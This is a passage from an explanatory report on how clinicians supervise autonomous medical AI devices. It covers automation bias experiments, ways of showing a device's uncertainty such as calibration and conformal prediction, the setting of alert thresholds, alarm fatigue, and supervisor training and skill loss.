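In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse tried to change the doctor's mind after the doctor had decided whether to stop the dose. The nurse had three scripted attempts, which covered the technology's benefits, its limitations and the legal position. The doctor's decision stayed the same in 36 of 38 cases. In the other two, junior doctors who had decided to stop the unsafe dose agreed to let it go ahead.

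Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and a real ward could be worse. The doctors in the simulation had no history with the nurse and held a more senior position. On a ward, a nurse who wants to stop a pump may have to contradict a consultant who has trusted it for months.

Wrong advice from people can be as harmful as wrong advice from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A second opinion is therefore a better safeguard if the second person assesses the patient before hearing what the device or the first person decided.

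### When unsafe doses are rare

Doctors in the experiment stopped about 63 unsafe and 44 safe recommendations, so 59% of their stops were justified. That share depends heavily on how often the advice is unsafe. If p is the proportion of unsafe recommendations and doctors behave as they did at Imperial, the share of justified stops is

0.83p / (0.83p + 0.29(1 − p))

In the experiment, p was one third. No hospital would use a device that unsafe, so the table applies the same two stopping rates to 1,000 recommendations from safer devices.

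| Unsafe recommendations per 1,000 | Unsafe, stopped | Unsafe, not stopped | Safe, stopped | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 (as in the experiment) | 276 | 57 | 193 | 59% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 261 | 24% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 287 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 290 | 0.3% |

With 10 unsafe recommendations in 1,000, only about one stop in 36 is justified. If the device made one decision an hour, as in the experiment, it would give an unsafe dose about once every four days, and the doctor would take over about every three and a half hours. In practice the stops would cluster, since a doctor who disagrees with the dose at 3:00 will probably disagree at 4:00 too. Even so, a ward that interrupted the device so often would get little benefit from automation.

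Most of these stops would do little direct harm if the doctor then gave a sensible dose, whereas a missed extreme dose could be fatal, so a supervisor might be right to accept many unnecessary stops. But people who keep finding that their stops were unnecessary are likely to become more reluctant to stop the device. Suppose this reluctance leads a doctor to stop only 5% of safe doses, but also only 60% of unsafe ones. If 10 in 1,000 doses are unsafe, about one stop in nine is now justified, which feels much better, but four unsafe doses reach patients instead of two.

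At that failure rate, if doctors still stopped 83% of unsafe doses, at least half of their stops would be justified only if they stopped no more than about 0.8% of safe doses. A rate that low is hardly possible when experienced doctors disagree so much about the right dose. It is more realistic for blood sugar, where a finger-prick test can show whether the reading is wrong.

### How supervision differs from the experiment

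The researchers asked the doctors about every dose. This is the most important feature of the experiment because it removed the main difficulty of supervision, which is noticing that there is a decision to make. The 83% figure is fair evidence about a clinician who confirms each dose, but much weaker evidence about one who has an override button and a second patient to look after.

The doctors had also worked out their own dose before seeing the recommendation, so they could compare the two. Somebody watching an autonomous device normally sees only the dose it is giving. A unit could copy this part of the experiment by having a nurse or doctor, perhaps once a shift, write down the dose they would expect and then look at the pump.

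Other conditions also made unsafe advice easier to spot. The doctors had no time pressure, and those in the eye-tracking group took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. They knew that the system had never been evaluated prospectively, which gave them a reason to be suspicious, whereas clinicians using an approved device on a ward expect it to work. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme unsafe doses to find a lower limit on how often doctors follow dangerous advice, so doctors would probably miss moderately wrong doses more often.

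The experiment also showed each patient at only one moment, so it did not test whether doctors would notice masking, which can happen without any single dose looking extreme.

The study also tested doctors, whereas on many wards a nurse would be the one watching an automated pump. Festor and colleagues point out that intensive care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and leave the nurse to adjust the dose. A researcher following a script played the only nurse in the simulation.

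### Why radiologists did worse

Radiologists seem far more easily misled in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks, after seeing a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

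| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures may overstate the damage. The radiologists never rated scans without suggestions, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Correct suggestions may have raised the 80% figures above what the radiologists would have managed alone. Other experiments included an unaided comparison and still found harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulation study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy well below its unaided level.

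The intensive care doctors did better partly because the researchers counted success differently in the two studies. A radiologist had to choose exactly the right category, so one who distrusted a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong category still failed. A doctor at Imperial succeeded by stopping the dose, even if the replacement dose was poor. The frequency of errors cannot explain the difference, since the advice was wrong about equally often, in a third of trials at Imperial and in 30% of the later mammograms.

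The AI's errors were also easier to recognise in intensive care. High blood pressure on the monitor is a clear reason not to give much more vasopressor. A wrong BI-RADS category may be only a step or two from the right one, and the radiologist has little besides the same ambiguous image to check it against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Ten correct suggestions in a row also probably built more trust among the radiologists than a single safe dose did among the intensive care doctors, whose system was described as unproven.

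Experience helped the radiologists more than it helped the intensive care doctors, perhaps because anyone with a few months in intensive care can recognise an extreme dose. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of "unremarkable" ratings fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The evidence is weak, with only three readers at each level of experience, but it suggests that hospitals should not assume a new doctor can supervise a device as well as an expert can.

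### When the software misses something

In all these experiments the software displayed something wrong. A supervisor also has to notice when a device fails to report something it should have. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag.

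Without AI, the median reader detected 71% of those 14 cancers. With AI, the figure was 39%, or four to five more cancers missed, apparently because the lack of a mark misled readers. False marks did not mislead them. On 14 scans without cancer that the AI had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 21% unaided and 39% with AI.

The eye-tracking results are less clear. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. Their looks were also about 0.02 seconds shorter on some scans, but the sources disagree about which. The conference abstract by Taib and colleagues says the false alarms, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full paper, says the missed cancers. Differences this small hardly explain the fall in detection. *Influence of AI Decision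 Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 study, suggests a more plausible mechanism. It found that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They detected cancer more accurately overall, but a cancer that the software has missed lies in the part they look at less.

Nearly half of the 60 scans had an AI error, far more than in routine screening, and all the readers did the unaided round first. The fall in detection also applies only to cancers that the AI missed. When the AI is usually right, patients as a group can do better even if supervisors catch fewer of its errors. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common.

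The readers in Nottingham's experiment still had to examine every scan, but on a ward, a device may fail when nobody is looking, and staff may see too few cases to recognise a pattern. Sánchez gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, but when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

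None of these experiments tested whether clinicians notice a slow deviation during a long, quiet shift. Tse and colleagues used suction sounds to test unprompted noticing, but during a short, busy operation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of research on clinicians working with AI, reports that few studies mention the difficulty of taking a task back from automation, and that none had systematically tested it prospectively.

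## Showing the device's uncertainty

An uncertainty indicator is meant to make supervision easier by marking the device's doubtful decisions, so that the supervisor can check those and leave the rest alone. The simplest kind is a percentage, like the one behind the York pump's uncertainty marker.

A hypothetical device treats low blood pressure in intensive care with either extra fluid or a vasopressor. For one patient, it reports 70% for fluid and 30% for the vasopressor, and starts the fluid. Before letting it continue, the nurse needs to know whether the 70% is accurate, and whether fluid and a vasopressor are the only treatments this patient might need.

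### Checking the percentage

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the device is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 decisions it makes at 70% confidence are right. One patient's case cannot show whether the device is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated device will get about 30 of those 100 decisions wrong.

To check calibration, the manufacturer or hospital collects past decisions whose correct answers are now known, groups them by the device's stated confidence, and counts how many in each group were right. The figures below are invented.

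| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| 80% | 150 | 108 | 72% |
| 95% | 800 | 704 | 88% |

This device is overconfident. The average gap between stated and actual accuracy, weighted by group size, is about 7 percentage points. The top group matters most, because a nurse is least likely to check a decision marked 95%. The bottom group is too small to show much, because even a perfectly calibrated device could by chance get anywhere from about 23 to 37 of its 50 decisions right.

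*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which tested how people answer questions with AI help, cites 2017 research showing that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated and often make mistakes at high confidence. A manufacturer can rescale a device's confidence percentages to match its observed accuracy, but the correction holds only for patients like those in the sample used to measure that accuracy.

A check like this needs a right answer to compare with. Eye screening has one, the expert grading of each photograph, but fluid dosing does not, so a "right" dose may only mean one that clinicians in the past would have given.

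Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration in a smaller group. Suppose a device makes 400 decisions at 70% confidence, one per patient, and gets 280 right, as it should. It might have been right for 240 of 320 typical patients (75%) but only 40 of 80 patients with kidney failure (50%). A nurse looking after a patient with kidney failure would then see 70% on the screen, although the device is right only half the time for such patients.

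A calibrated percentage isn't necessarily useful. A device that is right 91% of the time could report 91% confidence in every decision. It would be perfectly calibrated, but the percentage wouldn't help the nurse choose which decisions to check.

### When neither option fits

Many AI models calculate a score for each option and then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula is

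percentage for option i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all options

With two options, the percentages depend only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 6.00 and 5.15 give 70% and 30%, and so do scores of 1.00 and 0.15.

Now suppose the patient's blood pressure is low because air trapped in the chest is pressing on the heart. The patient needs a doctor to drain the air, but the device can only choose between fluid and a vasopressor. Both treatments might score badly, say −3 for fluid and −7 for the vasopressor. The formula turns these scores into 98% for fluid and 2% for the vasopressor. The percentages only compare the available options, so the device can show high confidence in a treatment even when neither suits the patient.

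Adding "neither" as a third option helps if the developers have enough examples of patients who fit neither category to train the model, but they cannot collect examples of everything that might happen on a ward.

Clinicians have noticed this problem. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes an expert, Lange, on a language model that gave recommendations for patients unlike any in its training, with the same confidence score as for a textbook case. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Eye-screening systems refuse poor photographs, but that does not solve this problem.

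The nurse therefore has to tell a close call from unfamiliar input. In a close call, the device's training data includes many similar patients, who did about equally well on either treatment. When the input is unfamiliar, the training data includes few similar patients or none.

| | One option far ahead | Options nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar patient | The device is probably right | A close call; either treatment may be acceptable, and the clinician may know something that decides it |
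| Unfamiliar patient | The percentage looks reassuring but means little | The low percentage may prompt a check, though both options could be wrong |

A bare percentage distinguishes the columns of this table but not the rows.

### Distance from the training data

Software can measure how far a new patient lies from the patients in the training data. Checking each measurement separately is not enough, because an unusual combination can consist of ordinary values. Fever normally raises the pulse, for instance, so a high temperature with a slow pulse is odd even if neither is extreme. A standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes this into account. For two measurements it is

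distance² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the numbers of standard deviations above or below average, and r is the correlation between the two measurements. With a correlation of 0.6, a patient whose temperature and pulse are both two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.2. If the temperature is two above and the pulse two below, the distance is 4.5. The second patient might be taking a drug that slows the heart, which is a good reason for a person to look at the treatment.

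The calculation covers only what the device measures. The patient with trapped air may have the same pulse and blood pressure as hundreds of patients who needed fluid. A doctor with a stethoscope would notice that one side of the chest is silent, but the device doesn't measure breath sounds. A patient can also be far from the training data and still respond normally, so setting the alert threshold at a short distance produces many unnecessary alerts.

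### The gap between predicted and measured response

A closed-loop device can also gauge its uncertainty by comparing the effect it predicted with the effect it measured. For example, it might give fluid and predict that blood pressure will rise from 58 to 66 within 15 minutes, but then measure 59, a gap of 7. If its predictions are typically off by about 4, a single gap of 7 is unremarkable, but three in a row in the same direction would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

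This signal could reveal the trapped air that distance from the training data did not. But it appears only after the patient has had 45 minutes of the wrong treatment, and trapped air can kill faster than that. The gap also does not identify its cause, which could be a disconnected line, a faulty pressure sensor or bleeding.

In devices that adapt to the patient, the gap between predicted and measured responses can close even though the patient is no better. This happens if the software lowers its estimate of how well fluid works in that patient after each disappointing result, which brings its next prediction closer to the measurement. A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping a copy of the original model and comparing the measurements with its predictions as well. Eye-screening software cannot use this signal because it gives no treatment and so has no response to measure.

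### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, along with a stated coverage, which is how often such sets should contain the right answer. In an example from *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), a program reports {B, D} at the 95% level, meaning that the patient's disease should be either B or D. Higher coverage requires larger sets.

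In the most common version, developers train the model and then run it on a calibration set, a separate group of cases with known answers. For each case, they score how poorly the correct answer fitted, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. With 99 cases and a target of 90%, they rank the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the limit.

Suppose the limit is 0.75. The set for each new patient then includes every option to which the model gives at least 25%. It contains both options for the patient with 70% for fluid and 30% for the vasopressor, but only fluid for a patient with 80% and 20%. The method works because a new patient of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking, and 90 of those places are within the limit.

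The stated coverage applies only to cases of the same kind as those used to calculate it. For the patient with trapped air, the device gives fluid 98%, so the set contains only fluid, which looks like certainty. If the ward starts to admit different patients, or a new sensor changes the readings, the stated coverage no longer applies. Coverage is also an average, so a 90% figure could combine 95% for common conditions with 60% for a rare one.

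The size of the calibration set also matters. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested the method on microscope images of nine types of colon tissue, with a target coverage of 90%. When they used only ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations produced coverage below 85%. This is close to the expected rate. With ten cases, the worst-fitting one sets the limit, so coverage falls below 85% if all ten come from the best-fitting 85% of images, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

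The usual guarantee is still mathematically correct, but it is an average over many fresh calibration sets. A hospital normally calibrates a device once and uses it on every patient, so an unlucky calibration sample affects all of them. In the experiment by Kladny and colleagues, the shortfall disappeared with 200 calibration cases. A hospital buying such a device should therefore ask how many cases the manufacturer used and how similar they are to its own patients.

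*Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes maps that show where software's outline of an organ is uncertain. The method needs the model's internal percentages, so it can't be used directly with commercial systems, and adding it to a device already in use may be impossible. Nobody has validated it in clinical practice.

It is also unclear what a clinician should do with a set. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set may show more clearly than a single answer that several options fit the evidence. It adds that theory does not fully define the best way to use one. An autonomous device cannot give every treatment in a set, so one workable rule would be to let it act alone when the set has one member and have it call the nurse when there is more than one.

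### Choosing when to alert

Whichever signal a device uses, someone has to decide how much uncertainty should trigger an alert. In an invented example, a well-calibrated device makes 1,000 decisions, with 95% confidence in 800 of them, 80% in 150 and 60% in 50. The expected errors in these groups are 40, 30 and 20, or 90 in all.

| Alert when confidence is | Alerts | Errors with an alert | Alerts for each error | Errors with no warning |
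|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 70 |
| Below 90% | 200 | 50 | 4 | 40 |
| Any level | 1,000 | 90 | 11 | 0 |

The indicator is clearly useful here, because the 200 decisions with alerts include 50 errors, while 200 chosen at random would include about 18. But the nurse still has to recognise each error. If nurses did as well as the doctors in the London simulation, who stopped 83% of extreme doses, they would catch about 42 of the 50.

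Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% adds 150 alerts and flags 30 more errors, so four out of five of the extra alerts are unnecessary. Whether a ward can tolerate this depends on how often the device makes a decision. The higher threshold produces about five alerts a day for each patient if the device makes one decision an hour, and about 58 if it makes one every five minutes, as many insulin pumps do.

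The harm from an error matters as much as its probability. Assuming that a check always finds the error, an alert is worthwhile when

(1 − confidence) × harm from a missed error > cost of a check

If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a check, the device should alert the nurse when its confidence falls below 90%. At 95% confidence, an alert is justified only if the error would do more than 20 times as much harm as the check. The threshold should therefore depend on the decision. An unnecessary bag of fluid usually does less harm than a large overdose of a vasopressor, so the threshold should be higher for the vasopressor.

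The remaining 40 errors, all in the 95% group, come with no warning. With the overconfident device in the calibration table, 96 errors would come with no warning, but the nurse could not tell the two devices apart by watching them because both would show the same alerts.

Software that only gives advice can hide its doubtful suggestions. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) recommends showing clinicians only the suggestions above a confidence threshold, because each doubtful one takes work to check. A device that controls blood pressure cannot simply withhold a doubtful decision, because the patient needs some treatment until the nurse arrives. Its manufacturer has to choose what the device will do in the meantime for every alert, as the York team did for its pump's handovers.

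### What clinicians do with the information

An uncertainty indicator may change how people treat the decisions it does not flag. *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in an experiment with four experienced cancer doctors at a Swedish hospital. Before radiotherapy for prostate cancer, a doctor has to outline the prostate and the rectum on a scan. Software drew the outlines for 35 patients, and the doctors corrected them. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same outlines again, this time with a coloured map of the software's uncertainty.

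The map came from ten versions of the model, each trained on a different portion of the data. Uncertainty was low where the ten agreed. Three of the doctors worked 14% to 33% faster with the map, saving one or two minutes a patient. The fourth doctor only estimated the time. In the areas of lowest uncertainty, the doctors changed 50% fewer points than they had without the map.

Some of those changes were probably unnecessary, in which case the map saved effort. But the ten versions share most of their training data and can all make the same mistake, which a doctor who trusts the map would leave uncorrected. The doctors also warned that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to correct anything outside the coloured areas. Rogowski and colleagues always had the doctors work without the map first, so some of the time saved may have come from practice.

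Displaying uncertainty can also raise trust when no one knows whether that trust is justified. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports 270 evaluations by nine physicians. With uncertainty displayed, their trust in the software's outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trainee doctors' trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7. Higher trust and shorter reviews are welcome if the outlines are good, but can lead to automation bias if they are bad.

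Clinicians reading breast ultrasounds became more cautious when the software displayed low confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) describes an online experiment with 28 US clinicians, mostly radiologists. They judged sets of ten images, first without help, then with the software's diagnosis, and then with percentages and other information added. The software was right about 81% of the time. When it displayed less than 90% confidence, clinicians' trust fell by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and their agreement by 0.19 points, compared with seeing no percentage. They also took longer to make their diagnoses.

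Rezaeian and colleagues state in their summary that high confidence substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, but their analysis supports this only weakly. Trust rose by 0.10 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.169). They report that accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points with high confidence, which they list as statistically significant, and by 8.7 points with low confidence, which they list as not significant. This is odd enough to suggest a mistake in the table. Images that give software low confidence are also often hard for people, so clinicians might have slowed down on them even without seeing a percentage. Everyone went through the conditions in the same order, so practice and fatigue could also have affected the results.

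Experts may accept wrong answers even when they can see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified images of blood cells after seeing a model's prediction and its uncertainty. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of those 30 responses concerned predictions with misleadingly low uncertainty scores. Five people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the experiment shows that an uncertainty indicator can be wrong in the same cases as the device.

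Explaining the uncertainty may not help much either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared about 200 people who received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged 5.8, 5.7 and 5.8 out of 7, and they rated their reliance on the AI about equally. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high (5.9) than when it was low (5.6). These are all self-ratings, which may not match what people did.

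A device should show its uncertainty in a way that leads people to rely on it less when it is wrong and no less when it is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which hedged wording made people accept fewer AI answers, whether right or wrong, without improving accuracy. It also describes an experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people had difficulty with the same cases as the AI. A nurse alerted to a close call between fluid and a vasopressor may have the same problem. The nurse can add much more when the alert concerns something the device cannot measure, such as missing breath sounds on one side of the chest.

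*AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 study in which AI advice improved diagnostic accuracy more when it included confidence scores. In the paper's own experiment, however, confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer.

### Faster takeovers in driving simulators

The closest experiments on supervisors who are busy with other tasks come from driving. In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) gave drivers other tasks to do in a simulated, highly automated car. Only some drivers saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, those drivers had a longer time to collision, the time left before a crash if nobody changes speed or direction. They also seemed to have better situational awareness, and they trusted the automation more even though they better understood that it could fail.

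Helldin and colleagues, also in 2013, used a more detailed display of seven bars, each representing a level of the car's certainty. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than those who didn't, and spent longer on other tasks beforehand. A hospital would want both effects from a device that frees nurses for other work.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018), in *Automation transparency*, later tested a display that changed continuously with an automated car's uncertainty. Drivers took over more safely and adjusted where they looked to match the level of uncertainty, but their workload rose and the display interfered with their other tasks. Similarly, a nurse who has to keep checking a changing percentage on a device has less attention for other patients.

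The driving simulator results are good evidence that a timely warning helps a distracted person take over. They are weaker evidence about failures outside the design limits, where a device may give no warning. A nurse may also need more warning than a driver, because the nurse may have to cross the ward to reach the device.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many alarms that need no action respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. An uncertainty indicator can easily make it worse because it adds alerts about decisions, most of which are correct. In the threshold example, three out of four alerts triggered by confidence below 90% concern a correct decision.

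An alarm can be technically correct and still seem pointless. In *Unnecessary alarms*, Kass used four driving-simulator studies to examine when drivers think a collision warning is unnecessary. Warning systems calculate the time to collision from physical measurements, but drivers also consider what they are about to do. A driver about to change lanes does not need a warning about the car ahead. Similarly, a nurse who has just turned a patient knows why blood pressure has dipped, and learns nothing from an alert that the response was unexpected. If the nurse could record such events by pressing a button, the device could hold back the alert for a few minutes.

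Alerts also cluster, so the 58 a day from a device that runs every five minutes might come from just a few episodes. The device could sound an alert once per episode and again only if the situation gets worse. When the choice is close between two acceptable treatments, the device doesn't need to make a sound, because the nurse can review the choice on the next visit to the bedside.

### What to show besides the percentage

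A nurse who reads "70%" has to work out why the device is unsure, whether the problem is growing and what to do about it. A better indicator gives this information directly. For the patient with trapped air, the screen might show this:

*Blood pressure is not responding to fluid. Expected 66, measured 59. Third dose with little effect; 750 ml in 45 minutes. Fluid paused. Examine the patient now.*

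The first sentences give the reason, so the nurse checks the patient and the line instead of the dose settings. The third dose and the running total show the trend. The total is a better warning of masking than a single percentage, which can stay at 70% for an hour while the device gives more and more fluid. The last two sentences describe what the device is doing in the meantime and what the nurse needs to do.

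Research on explanations partly supports this approach. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2023 study in which people made better decisions about relying on an AI when explanations covered where and why it might fail than when they described its reasoning in general terms. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted cues that they could act on, that suited the case, and that did not clutter the screen.

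The reason on the screen should be a measurement wherever possible. "Not responding to fluid" describes what the device has measured, and the nurse can verify it. "Probable sepsis" would be a guess by software that has just had difficulty managing this patient, and it could lead a tired nurse to treat an infection and leave the air in the chest untreated.

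## Training supervisors and keeping their skills

An alert to examine the patient helps only if the nurse knows what to look for and can then give the drug by hand. Training for supervisors therefore has three aims: knowing the device's limits, checking its decisions instead of accepting them out of habit, and staying able to do the task without it. The FDA's training list and the York requirements touch on all three, but a course that achieves one aim can fail at another.

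Some of the most useful evidence on the limits of automation and how people check it comes from a simulated spacecraft at the Berlin Institute of Technology. Volunteers supervise a life-support system that automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within target ranges, much as a closed-loop device does. When a part breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair. The volunteers can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading disappears after ten seconds. Checking also takes time away from two other small tasks, as it takes a nurse's time away from other work.

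### Warnings and real failures

In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported an experiment with 24 people in which experiencing rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training reduced complacency, though it might not remove it completely. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an earlier report by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey in which the benefit was narrow. Trainees who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than other trainees did, but they looked at the system no more often while the aid was silent.

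Bahner and colleagues then tested an aid that fails to raise the alarm. They warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them which faults they had detected. All the students then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid missed two faults during this period and gave one wrong diagnosis at the end.

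| What the aid did in the test | Students who had only a warning | Students who had met missed faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% did not notice in time | 18% did not notice in time |
| Missed a second fault | 22% did not notice in time | 18% did not notice in time |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | About three quarters accepted it | About three quarters accepted it |

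With about a dozen students in each group, these percentages are rough, but the first row shows that a warning achieved little. One real miss then brought the warned students almost level with the others, so experiencing a failure seems to matter more than hearing about it. The first real miss on a ward may injure a patient, which is a good reason for clinicians to experience one in a simulator first.

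The bottom row shows that the benefit did not extend to a new kind of failure. Students who had learned to be wary when the aid raised no alarm still trusted its diagnoses. By analogy, a nurse who has practised with a pump that fails to sound its alarm may watch it more closely between alarms but still accept a wrong dose on its screen. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover each function of the device and how that function can fail.

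### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), used an aid closer to an autonomous device, because it carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed its diagnosis. They tested 88 engineering students who had already learned to diagnose and manage faults by hand. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students later saw a series of correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the early error accepted this final diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

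Trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid worked correctly again. The number of correct diagnoses in the series, five or 20, made no significant difference to how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis. That is mildly reassuring, but even the longer series took only about two hours, whereas a nurse might see a pump work correctly for months.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary checks. The other five had opened every reading that could have exposed the error, but four of them seem not to have properly taken in what the readings showed. A trainer who only counted checks would have passed all five. It is better to stop the exercise and ask trainees what a reading was and what it means.

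The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, even in experts. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since failures in training made errors rarer but did not eliminate them. Practice with an aid that always works is also quite different from practice with one that fails. But the Berlin students took the test on the same day they encountered the failures, so these experiments cannot show whether the benefit lasts until a nurse needs it.

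### Doctors who had taken an AI course

Qazi and colleagues studied doctors instead of students in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

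Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These gaps were probably about twice as large in the cases with faulty advice, because the averages also include three cases with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, although they didn't have to.

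As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so without an untrained group for comparison, the trial can't show whether the course helped. It shows only that doctors were still prone to error after 20 hours of AI training. The course also seems to have covered language models in general, whereas the Berlin trainees encountered failures of the particular aid they were about to use.

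With both written advice and autonomous action, a person may accept a machine's wrong decision without checking it. But advice, unlike a pump's dose, has no effect until somebody acts on it, and these doctors, like those at Imperial, knew they had a decision to make. A pump's mistake, though, often has a measurable effect, such as rising blood sugar, which gives the nurse a second chance to catch it. The trial therefore provides reasonable evidence about automation bias but little evidence about complacency.

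A better display may help even trained doctors. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. The model's recommendations again contained three planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's average accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score for each case came from three other language models, so these doctors had a second opinion as well as a clearer display. A pump manufacturer would need a comparable independent check, such as a second sensor, for the same effect.

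Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* (2026) describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI system when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. It may therefore help to have trainees write down the dose they expect before they look at the pump, much as the doctors in the London simulation did.

Medical schools have begun to try such teaching. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students had a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. The pilot prepares students to question advice, but they will need separate practice with machines that act without being asked.

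### Do clinicians lose skill?

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

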